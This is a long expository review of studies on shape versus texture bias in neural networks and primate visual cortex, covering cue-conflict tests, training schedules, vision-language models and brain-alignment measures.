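In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training. As Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without a visible contour. Others were filled with many small objects, which preserved inner details but removed the usual large outline.

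No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026) mentions cats that networks labeled "crossword puzzle". Südostschweiz attributes the weakness to networks relying mainly on local details, surface patterns and textures, while the human brain prioritizes overall form.

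This is compatible with some transformers coming close to human performance on the anagrams, because the two tests provide different information. The pieces of an anagram contain painted detail, so a network can identify an eye, a trunk or a leg and use how they fit together. With a silhouette, it has only the outer contour. A network could therefore be good at relating parts that it recognises by their details and still be poor at recognising an animal from its outline.

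The two studies also use different standards. A network can do worse than people on silhouettes and still recognise many of them, as VGG-19 did in 2018. Reproducing the whole human pattern is an even stricter standard, because a network could fail by recognising isolated textures better than people do. The small objects are harder to interpret, since a car at a tenth of its usual size still has the outline of a car. Like the rows of bottles in the cue-conflict images, that picture removes global shape only at the scale of the whole image.

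The idea that networks rely on local details fits VGG-19 and ResNet-50 much better than the best transformers. DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP solve most of the anagrams, which they could not do using only details smaller than a puzzle piece. But this doesn't show that they recognise outlines as people do, and the silhouette results are evidence against it.

Networks may struggle with silhouettes partly for reasons other than shape. Baker and colleagues tested the same 40 silhouettes in three color schemes. The correct label was among the top five guesses for 20 silhouettes in black on white, 7 in white on black, and 9 in red on white.

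## Why does one network rely on texture and another on shape?

Most of the evidence suggests that networks that label images by texture have also learned about shape but give it little weight.

### Shape information that goes unused

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze the weights of an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the responses of one layer at a time. The classifier had to name either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. With 16 categories, random guessing is right 6.25 per cent of the time.

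Using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified shape correctly 77.9 per cent of the time and texture 65.6 per cent, although AlexNet itself labels most such images by texture. Using the output of ResNet-50's last layer before averaging, it scored 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. Shape accuracy then fell through AlexNet's final layers and across ResNet-50's averaging step. The drop in ResNet-50 is expected because averaging discards position. The shape figures may somewhat overstate what the networks have learned, because a classifier that uses a whole grid of responses can pick up the layout of an object's contours even if the network has learned little about shape.

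In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues found unused shape information in another way. They took a small ResNet trained on photographs of 20 ImageNet classes and retrained it on stylised images, changing only the numbers that rescale and shift each channel and leaving the filters as they were. The network then gave the shape's label for 130 of 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. On the 100 images whose texture also belonged to one of its classes, it gave the texture's label for 13, down from 39. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks learn shape-based features but give them little weight. However, shifting a channel before rectification can also change which patterns it responds to, so the retraining did a little more than reweight existing features.

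Line drawings have almost no surface texture, so they are a useful test of what the early layers provide. *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020) used 42 objects, each shown as a photograph, a faithful line drawing and a much simplified sketch. People named nearly all of them. VGG-16 did well on the photographs but badly on the drawings and sketches.

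For each layer, Singer and colleagues measured how much the network's responses differed between every pair of objects, once for the photographs and once for the drawings, and compared the two sets of differences. The two sets agreed well up to the fourth pooling step, so when two objects' photographs produced similar responses, their drawings did too. After that step, the agreement dropped sharply.

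They then froze the layers up to the fourth pooling step and retrained the later ones on about 50 drawings for each ImageNet class. The network now recognised the 42 line drawings about as well as the photographs, so the features its early and middle layers had learned from photographs were good enough for drawings. But the retrained layers contain most of VGG-16's weights, so they had plenty of room to learn new combinations of those features. Neither this retraining nor training on stylised photographs improved the network's poor accuracy on the simplified sketches, which distort an object's parts as well as removing its surface.

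### Repainting the training images

If ordinary networks neglect shape because texture is enough to label their training images, then making texture useless should change what they rely on. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph is redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A photograph of a lemur keeps its main contours but gets brushstrokes in place of fur. Because the painting is unrelated to the label, the brushstrokes don't help predict the label.

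They used a faster method of style transfer than the one behind the cue-conflict images. It runs the photograph through a network and changes each channel's responses a to

â = σ′ · (a − μ)/σ + μ′,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation for the photograph, and μ′ and σ′ are those for the painting. A second network turns the altered responses back into an image. If a channel's responses at three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the painting has a mean of 5 and half the spread, they become 4, 5 and 6. The strongest response is still in the same place, but the averages now match the painting.

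Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested networks on stylised images instead of ordinary photographs, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy fell from 92.9 to 79.0 per cent. Accuracy fell further for BagNets, which classify images using only small patches. BagNet-9 dropped from 70.0 to 10.0 per cent, and BagNet-33 from 86.4 to 48.9. Small patches are therefore much less useful for classifying stylised images than photographs.

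The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images got 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs right, while the one trained on photographs got only 16.4 per cent of stylised images right. The experiment shows that the same design can learn to rely on either texture or shape. But stylising changes colours, contrast and fine detail all at once, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

### Crops, blur and noise

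Researchers usually alter photographs at random during training, a practice called augmentation. The most common alteration is a random crop, which may cover as little as 8 per cent of the photograph and is then enlarged to full size. A crop that small from a photograph of a cat often contains plenty of fur and hardly any outline.

Hermann and colleagues found that cropping images at the centre rather than at random raised shape bias in all four networks they tested, for instance from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in ResNet-50 and from 28.2 to 37.5 per cent in AlexNet. Centre crops also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by between 3 and 9 points.

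Other alterations discourage a network from relying on texture. Blur and noise damage fine surface detail more than large contours, and distorting the colours makes colour a less reliable clue. Hermann and colleagues added such changes one at a time to a ResNet-50's training, so each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Shape chosen | Texture chosen | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 |
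|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

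The share of images labelled by shape more than tripled, so the ratio didn't rise only because the network got worse at texture. Accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Ge and colleagues found that raising shape bias often increases errors among closely related classes, such as breeds of dog.

### What the network has to predict

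The labels might be responsible for texture bias, since they require the network to tell dog breeds apart. Self-supervised training uses no labels and instead gives the network a task based on the images alone. Hermann and colleagues trained networks this way, froze the convolutional layers, and added a classifier trained on ImageNet to measure shape bias in the usual way.

One task was to identify whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Training on this task raised AlexNet's shape bias from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent and ResNet-50's from 21.9 to 32.3 per cent, perhaps because a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help with it. Nearly all of ResNet-50's gain came from choosing the texture less often (29.8 per cent of images, down from 48.2), as it chose the shape about as often as before (14.2 per cent, compared with 13.5).

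ResNet-50's shape bias fell to 14.4 per cent when it was trained on another task, which was to match differently altered versions of the same photograph and distinguish them from other photographs. SimCLR, a later method based on the same idea, raised it to 37.0 per cent. But SimCLR blurs the photographs and distorts their colours, and a network trained with ordinary labels and the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent. The alterations therefore probably mattered more than the absence of labels.

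Captions are a third kind of training signal. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 60 per cent for the large transformer version of CLIP, which learns from captions. It cites earlier work in which this kind of training raised the shape bias of transformers but not of convolutional networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that smaller networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape.

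CLIP also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so captions may not fully explain its shape bias. But more images alone don't raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested a ResNet-50 whose self-supervised training used 100 million additional images. Its shape bias was 21 per cent, the same as the ordinary version's.

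### Convolution, attention and pooling

A convolutional network's design could still predispose it to texture. To check, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with two independent labels, one for shape and one for texture. The cleanest test used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. A big H built from small S's has the shape "H" and the texture "S". Both cues are letters, so neither is harder in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and in less time than the small ones.

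Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape when they need it to predict the labels. The test doesn't show which cue they would use if texture and shape both predicted the label, as both usually do in photographs.

Hermann and colleagues found that replacing convolution's fixed filters with attention in a ResNet-50 had little effect on shape bias, which was 20.2 per cent with attention and 23.2 per cent with convolution. Unlike in a vision transformer, each position could attend only to neighbours within a window seven positions wide. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues cite work that found vision transformers more shape-biased than convolutional networks by default.

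Wider receptive fields might encourage a convolutional network to use larger shapes. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) widened the receptive fields of ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, by dilating its max pooling. Max pooling with a window of three normally compares the responses at positions 1, 2 and 3, but with a dilation of 2 it compares those at positions 1, 3 and 5. The researchers froze the network's filters and trained only a new final layer for each of six small collections of images. They also tested a version trained on ImageNet with dilated filters from the start.

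| Images | Ordinary network | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend dilated pooling for collections in which shape dominates. They identify these by smoothing away fine detail and measuring how similar the images remain, on a scale where 1 means identical. Four collections pass their threshold of 0.8, but dilated pooling helped with only two, silhouettes and traffic signs. It did slightly worse on sketches, which have the highest score (0.999).

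Sawada and colleagues interpret the large loss on dog breeds as reduced reliance on texture. The loss could equally reflect damage to the network, since the frozen filters now receive inputs unlike those they learned from. They didn't run a cue-conflict test, which might have separated the two explanations. The dilated filters could adapt during training, so their gains on sketches, silhouettes and anime faces are better evidence that a wider view helps with shape.

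### Simple features come first

None of this explains why training should favour texture when an ordinary photograph contains both cues. One proposal is that networks prefer whatever is easiest to compute. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured this for 10,000 features of a ResNet-50, each a direction across the channels of its second-to-last layer. The complexity of a feature z is

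K(z) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I(ℓ, z),

where n is the number of layers and I(ℓ, z) measures how much a simple linear classifier can learn about the feature from layer ℓ. If I is 0.8 at each of four layers, K is 0.2. If it is 0 at the first three and 0.8 at the last, K is 0.8, because the network has to do most of its work before the feature becomes available.

Fel and colleagues grouped similar features. The simple ones responded to the colours of sky and grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, while the complex ones responded to things like ears, curves, whiskers and insects' legs. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Complex features also tended to have less influence on the network's decisions. During training, the important features became available at earlier and earlier layers.

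The order of learning could matter because of how training corrects errors. With the usual measure of error, the correction to the right class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. Suppose learning about fur raises p for photographs of cats from 0.1 to 0.95. Then 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.05, so the network learns very little about outlines from those photographs afterwards. Training on stylised images would prevent this, because learning textures first would not reduce the error.

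This account fits the findings, but Fel and colleagues studied a single network, and simplicity isn't the same as texture. A line is simple by their measure but isn't a texture, and some textures depend on intricate combinations of edges. Their results support a preference for easily computed features. That preference will favour texture over shape only where texture is easier to compute.

### Learning to see like an infant

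Newborns see blurred, pale images with little contrast, and their sight sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, built a training schedule from measurements of human sight between birth and the age of 25. Each pass through the training images stands for a certain number of months, and the program alters the images to match that age:

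- It blurs them, less and less as the network "ages".
- It mixes the colour image with a grey version, in the proportion S · colour + (1 − S) · grey, where S rises from 0 to 1.
- It splits them into waves, from coarse to fine, and deletes every wave weaker than a threshold, which falls with age.

The tests used sharp images. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The mildest schedule raised shape bias to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. A stronger one raised shape bias to 83 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the strongest raised shape bias to 90 per cent, within the human range. Lu and colleagues chose these three schedules by their results on a smaller collection, but kept the settings unchanged for ecoset and ImageNet. Eight other designs, including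 transformers, also became much more shape-biased.

Earlier attempts had concentrated on blur, which mattered little. The blur schedule alone gave a shape bias of 41 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the contrast schedule alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong waves carry the large structures in an image, whereas weak ones carry mostly texture, even when they are coarse. Shuffling the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same range of alterations in random order, also made its shape bias markedly lower for most of training.

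They also tested the networks on scenes whose elements form a large hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 per cent of these images, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images in 14.3 per cent, and the one with the strongest infant schedule in 36.2 per cent. This test is harder to pass by using local contours. As with the anagrams, training on stylised images helped little.

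*Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes* describes a related schedule for self-supervised training on videos of objects, in which the images go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

### Vision-language models and prompts

A vision-language model connects an image network, called the encoder, to a language model so users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to a range of these models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and several that used CLIP as their encoder. When the models had to pick one of the 16 categories, their shape bias was between 53 and 74 per cent, well above ResNet-50's and well below that of people.

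In vision-language models, the language model also affects the choice between shape and texture. The shape bias of these models ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than that of the image encoder alone. The models were also very confident in their answers. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had both the shape and the texture among its top two answers for only 17.7 per cent of the images, which suggests that the losing cue had little influence.

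Users can influence whether a model relies on texture or shape through the wording of a prompt, within limits. Asking a model to identify the texture or the shape changed its answers, and asking for texture changed them more. Gavrikov and colleagues then used a language model to search for the most effective prompts, which moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 per cent with little change in accuracy. They searched using the test images, so it's unclear how well the prompts would work on new images. Instructions don't fully steer people either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, the participants still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

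Newer models respond to prompts very well for some cues and poorly for others. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families on seven conflicts between cues. None compares texture with shape directly, but one combines the coarse detail of one image with the fine detail of another. People named the image that supplied the coarse detail 79.5 per cent of the time, and no model did so more than 61 per cent of the time. Coarse and fine detail correspond only loosely to shape and texture, because a sharp outline also needs fine detail.

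The researchers optimised prompts on one set of classes and tested them on another. In the four models they tried to steer, prompts could direct the answer to the left or right half of a picture almost perfectly. Prompts for the coarse image raised its share to only 57 to 68 per cent, and with prompts for the fine image, that image's share reached 48 to 67 per cent. Showing the models five worked examples didn't help.

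Gavrikov and colleagues looked for the cause by training linear classifiers on each layer. The classifiers identified the objects in the left and right halves with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy, but the coarse and fine images with at most 72 per cent. A prompt can't select information that the language model doesn't receive in a usable form. When they added 32 trained vectors to the encoder's input and kept the model's own weights frozen, the coarse image's share rose to about 99 per cent in both models they tried, and the fine image's to 99 and 87 per cent. The encoders could therefore separate the two images, but ordinary prompts couldn't make them do so because they enter the model after the encoder has processed the image.

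### Does more shape bias bring more robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues also claim in their paper's title that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Their ResNet-50 trained on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on every kind of distortion they tried except blur, including noise and changes in contrast, although it had never seen these distortions in training. Accuracy on undistorted photographs improved only slightly, from 76.1 to 76.7 per cent, and only when they trained on both stylised and ordinary images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones.

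However, stylising the images both makes texture useless for predicting the label and exposes the network to a huge variety of surfaces. Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, black-and-white pictures of an image's contours. Edge maps favour shape without adding variety of style. The table gives results for networks that all scored about 87 per cent on ordinary photographs. The middle columns show the number of answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column gives average accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

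| Training images besides photographs | Shape | Texture | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

A network trained with edge maps classified images by shape four times as often as the ordinary network, but did slightly worse on corrupted photographs. The most robust network classified only 22 images by shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety of style produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

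They rank the networks by the number of shape answers. By the usual ratio, however, the network trained on stylised photographs has the highest shape bias, at 34/36 or 94 per cent, and the one trained on edge maps has 75 per cent. This weakens their claim that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylising. Their main conclusion holds by either measure, because the edge-map network is much more shape-biased than the ordinary one but no more robust, and the most robust network has a ratio of only 63 per cent.

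Other ways of raising shape bias lead to a similar result. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that training on adversarial images made texture-biased networks shape-biased. The resulting networks did better on pictures without texture, but no better on ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Shape bias didn't predict performance across all their tests. Among networks trained on adversarial images, those with a shape bias near 50 per cent were best at resisting adversarial changes and at recognising sketches and cartoons. Among the rest, networks with a higher shape bias were somewhat better at recognising sketches and cartoons, but shape bias was related to little else. Across all 48, the more shape-biased a network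 was, the worse it did on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite. Among 16 networks of different designs trained with the same settings, shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a better design may extract more of every kind of information, including shape, while a training method that suppresses texture removes information that helps classify ImageNet images. The doubts that Kim and colleagues and others raised about cue-conflict images also apply to all of these figures.

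The infant schedule raised both shape bias and robustness. When noise, blur and weather effects were at their most severe, networks trained with it were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones, and under one strong adversarial attack their accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent. The contrast schedule contributed most to both improvements. But the robustness may come from training on so many blurred, low-contrast images rather than from shape bias, just as training on stylised images may help by exposing a network to unusual surfaces. Testing whether shape itself makes the difference would require training a network on equally degraded images without raising its shape bias.

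## Does human vision work by edges and shapes?

In the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues, people answered by shape about 96 per cent of the time, and much of the later research treats human vision as the standard that networks fail to meet. But people's answers don't show that the brain reaches them by joining edges into shapes, just as ResNet-50's answers don't show what its middle layers represent.

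Primates recognise objects mainly with the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs forward from the back of the head along the underside of the brain. Its main stages are V1, V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The usual description of this chain resembles the textbook account of networks. As *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises it, cells in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, some cells in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and later regions combine information over larger areas to represent more complex shapes.

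### Texture in the second area

V2 doesn't fit this description well. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, note that in anaesthetised macaques, V2 cells are substantially selective for the statistics of natural textures, while V1 cells are only weakly selective. They trained two monkeys to judge whether a picture looked more like a natural texture or more like noise. The responses of single cells were much less informative about the correct answer than the monkeys' judgments were, but V2 cells came closer than V1 cells.

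In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) studied the responses of whole populations of cells. They varied a texture's structure and contrast separately, then trained classifiers to read out each one from the responses. The classifiers could identify the structure regardless of contrast using responses from V2 or V4, but not V1, and they did much better with V4 than with V2.

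So texture becomes easier to read out just after the stage that detects edges, much as texture channels become common in the third layer of InceptionV1. V4 also has cells that respond to curved boundaries, so the brain, like the network, appears to use edges to detect both textures and shapes.

### One photograph and two scrambled copies

The textbook account could still be right about the later areas, some of which respond more to one category, such as faces or places, than to others. Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner tested these category-selective regions in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022).

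Jagadeesh and Gardner synthesised scrambled versions of photographs by matching Gram matrices from VGG-19. They could preserve more complex features by matching deeper layers, and keep features closer to their original places by computing the matrices separately for each cell of a grid instead of once for the whole image.

Participants saw a photograph of an object alongside two scrambled versions and had to choose the odd one out. They easily found the photograph, even when the scrambled versions contained similar complex features.

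Jagadeesh and Gardner then tried to make the same choice using brain activity measured in a scanner. Suppose the activity for the photograph differs by 10 units from the activity for each scrambled version, while the activity for the two scrambled versions differs by only 4. The photograph is then the odd one out. If all three differences are about 10, the photograph does not stand out. Category-selective cortex was closer to the second case, and they could not identify the photograph from its activity. They also failed using a model of macaque IT or networks trained on ImageNet.

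Noisy measurements don't explain the failure, because the same data could predict how well people sorted images into categories. The networks' failure is less informative, since the scrambled images were made to match the statistics of one such network. A scanner also averages over very large numbers of neurons, so cells that respond only to the correct arrangement could exist while barely affecting the average.

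The measurements did contain some information about arrangement. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted them differently for each image, the result matched the natural arrangement of features better. They conclude that this cortex does not explicitly encode objects but provides "a basis set of texture-like features" from which the brain can learn to recognise new objects.

### Pictures nobody can name

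Object-selective cortex also has a large-scale layout. Some parts respond more to animals and others to inanimate objects, with a similar division between big and small things. In *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream* (2018), Bria Long, Chen-Ping Yu and Talia Konkle asked whether this layout depends on recognising what is in the picture.

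Researchers used a texture-synthesis algorithm to turn pictures of animals and objects into "texforms", which keep the local texture and coarse form of the original but have no clear contours or three-dimensional shape. People can't tell what the original was. Yet according to *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, texforms produced the same large-scale layout of brain responses as the original pictures, even in late parts of the ventral stream.

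This shows that the layout doesn't require recognition. It could still come from shape rather than texture, because texforms keep an object's coarse form, which is a kind of shape. Long and colleagues found that measures of curvature predicted the responses to texforms well. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (Kramer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that people can still judge whether an unrecognisable texform came from an animal or an object, and from something big or small. It also found that a few dozen neurons in a monkey's V1 or V4 carry enough information to make these distinctions.

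Visual features probably don't explain the whole layout of the visual cortex. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen compared animals with objects of nearly the same shape, such as a snake and a rope. Some regions responded more strongly to the animals and others to the objects. In several places, category explained part of the activity even after they accounted for how similar people found the outlines and textures.

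Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used pictures that look like different things when rotated. Every patch of texture is the same in both orientations, apart from its angle. The researchers conclude that the visual system processes whether something is alive, and not only the simpler features that usually go with being alive.

### Shape and texture in monkeys

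Electrodes avoid the averaging in brain scans, but researchers can rarely use them in healthy people. Jagadeesh and Livingstone (2024), in *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, recorded from the IT cortex of macaques looking at unfamiliar objects. The objects varied independently in shape, texture and pose, so the researchers could separate the effects of shape and texture.

The neurons responded to both texture and shape, but a classifier could read out texture more accurately. Jagadeesh and Livingstone also used the responses to match a sample to one of two objects, one with the same texture and the other with the same shape. The responses to the sample were consistently closer to those for the object with the same texture. This preference was about as strong as in the networks they tested.

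Monkeys may not recognise objects by shape as reliably as people do. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between pairs of object categories, then showed them the images made by Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80 to 89 per cent of the time. When an elephant's shape had the texture of chairs, they were right only 14 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the texture must have drawn them towards the wrong answer. Other combinations of shape and texture had less effect.

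So part of the puzzle comes from comparing one species' cortex with another's behaviour. But Jagadeesh and Gardner found a similar mismatch in people, who could easily see that a photograph was different even though their category-selective cortex didn't single it out.

### How behaviour could still follow shape

One proposed explanation is that the brain selects shape information at a later stage. Suppose, for example, that IT has 60 neurons whose responses change by 1 when an object's texture changes, and 40 whose responses change by 1 when its shape changes. An object that matches a sample only in texture then differs from it by 40, and one that matches only in shape differs by 60. If all neurons count equally, the object with the same texture is the better match. If a later area doubles the weight of the shape neurons, the differences become 80 and 60, and the object with the same shape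 is the better match.

Jagadeesh and Livingstone suggest that something of this kind happens after IT. The image-specific weights in the human experiment show that it is possible in principle, but not that the brain uses such weights. ResNet-50, by contrast, classifies mostly by texture, even though its last convolutional layer contains shape information.

Jagadeesh (2022) argues in the doctoral thesis *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* that attention is needed to change texture-like representations into a form better suited to perceiving objects. If so, experiments in which people or monkeys look at pictures passively would underestimate what the visual system can do during a task.

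The answer may also depend on which part of IT researchers measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel and Integrated Processing of Shape and Texture in Primate Inferotemporal cortex*, scanned macaques as they viewed animal textures such as fur, other textures such as wood, and silhouettes of animals and objects. In middle IT, the regions selective for animal texture and animal shape lay next to each other with little overlap, and electrode recordings confirmed that they contained different neurons. In anterior IT, further along the stream, the regions overlapped and neurons responded most strongly to combinations of the two. Researchers who recorded only from the texture-selective region of middle IT could therefore wrongly conclude that the whole area encodes texture.

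Another possibility is that shape information arrives later, perhaps through feedback from other areas. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found a difference in timing by running a version of feature visualisation on living neurons. They showed a macaque a set of computer-generated images, measured how strongly a recording site responded to each, and used the responses to choose the next set. They ran this search with two image generators at once, one that tends to produce texture-like patterns without whole objects and one that produces realistic pictures of objects. The table shows how often the search significantly increased the response.

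| Area | Texture-like images | Object-like images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, the best images of each kind produced about equally strong responses overall. But the texture-like images produced stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds after appearing, and the object-like images did from 110 milliseconds onwards. Units in convolutional networks always responded more to the texture-like images, even in the classification layer, although the gap was smaller there.

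The texture-like generator can also reproduce a much wider range of pictures than the other one, which may be why it did so well in V1. Wang and Ponce reply that this advantage should have appeared in every area, but it did not appear in posterior IT. The delay in the preference for objects is consistent with feedback, but they didn't block feedback to see whether the late preference disappeared, and slower processing within IT could also cause the delay.

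Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to local features that can appear in many objects, and even the late responses don't show that the neurons detect whole objects. At one site, for example, the search produced a brown curved surface with one generator and a bird with the other, and the bird's neck had a similar curved edge. The examples are persuasive, but the average effect is small. On Wang and Ponce's measure of similarity, pairs of images from the same site scored 0.414, and pairs from different sites scored 0.397.

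### What a Brain-Score measures

The resemblance between networks and the ventral stream is one reason people expect both to recognise objects in the same way. Researchers often measure it with Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with the brain activity and behaviour of humans and macaques. A typical test of brain activity shows the same images to a monkey and a network and predicts each recording site's response as

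r̂ = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + b,

where each a is the response of one unit in the network. The researchers fit the weights on some of the images and check the predictions on the others.

A network can predict a neuron's responses well even if the two respond to different features. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a four-legged animal, and every animal in the test photographs has fur. A network that detects only fur could predict the neuron well. Its predictions would fail for a black silhouette of an animal, but this failure would show up only if the test included one.

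*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) takes this doubt further. It points out that researchers have widely taken good predictions as evidence that networks and brains share the computations behind object recognition, yet making networks more accurate doesn't reliably improve the predictions. It attributes the match to texture-like representations that networks and brains share.

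Loke, Soerensen and colleagues tested the same idea earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024). They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw photographs, texture versions made with VGG-19, and objects cut out from their backgrounds. For each pair of images, they measured how much the brain responses differed and tried to predict that difference from the responses of five networks, including a vision transformer.

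When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' responses to those photographs predicted brain activity only marginally better than the networks' responses to the texture versions, which had no recognisable objects. The predictions were best when both the people and the networks were shown the texture versions. Loke and colleagues conclude that the networks predict brain activity largely because they share the brain's sensitivity to texture.

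"Texture" may be too specific a word for what networks and brain recordings share. Loke and colleagues confined their textures to the small receptive fields of VGG-19's first layer, so the shared information could be mostly colour, contrast and short edges. Scalp electrodes also locate brain activity only roughly, and they may miss a small region that represents global shape. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's knowledge of objects, but weaker evidence about what the brain as a whole represents.

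If shared textures explain the match, we might expect networks with higher Brain-Scores to represent textures more like people do. De Paolis and colleagues tested this with the twelve networks whose Gram matrices they had compared with human texture classes. A network's agreement with those classes was almost unrelated to its overall Brain-Score (correlation −0.13), its score for predicting brain activity (−0.17) or its score for predicting behaviour (−0.03).

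Twelve networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Ten of the twelve also belong to only three design families. And the human classes are words such as "striped" and "scaly", which people choose at the end of visual processing. A network could share texture features with V4 and still group textures differently from how people name them. So the two findings are in tension but don't contradict each other.

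De Paolis and colleagues also compared texture perception more directly, by asking 51 people to find the odd one out among three greyscale textures shown for 200 milliseconds. The responses of three vision transformers, a newer design than VGG-19, matched people's judgements better than VGG-19's did. *Texture discriminability in monkey inferotemporal cortex predicts human texture perception* compared the responses of 168 IT neurons to 16 textures with how easily people told the same textures apart, and the neurons' responses predicted people's performance. IT therefore seems to contain texture information in a form that is useful for human perception, so this information is unlikely to be only a by-product of recognising shapes.

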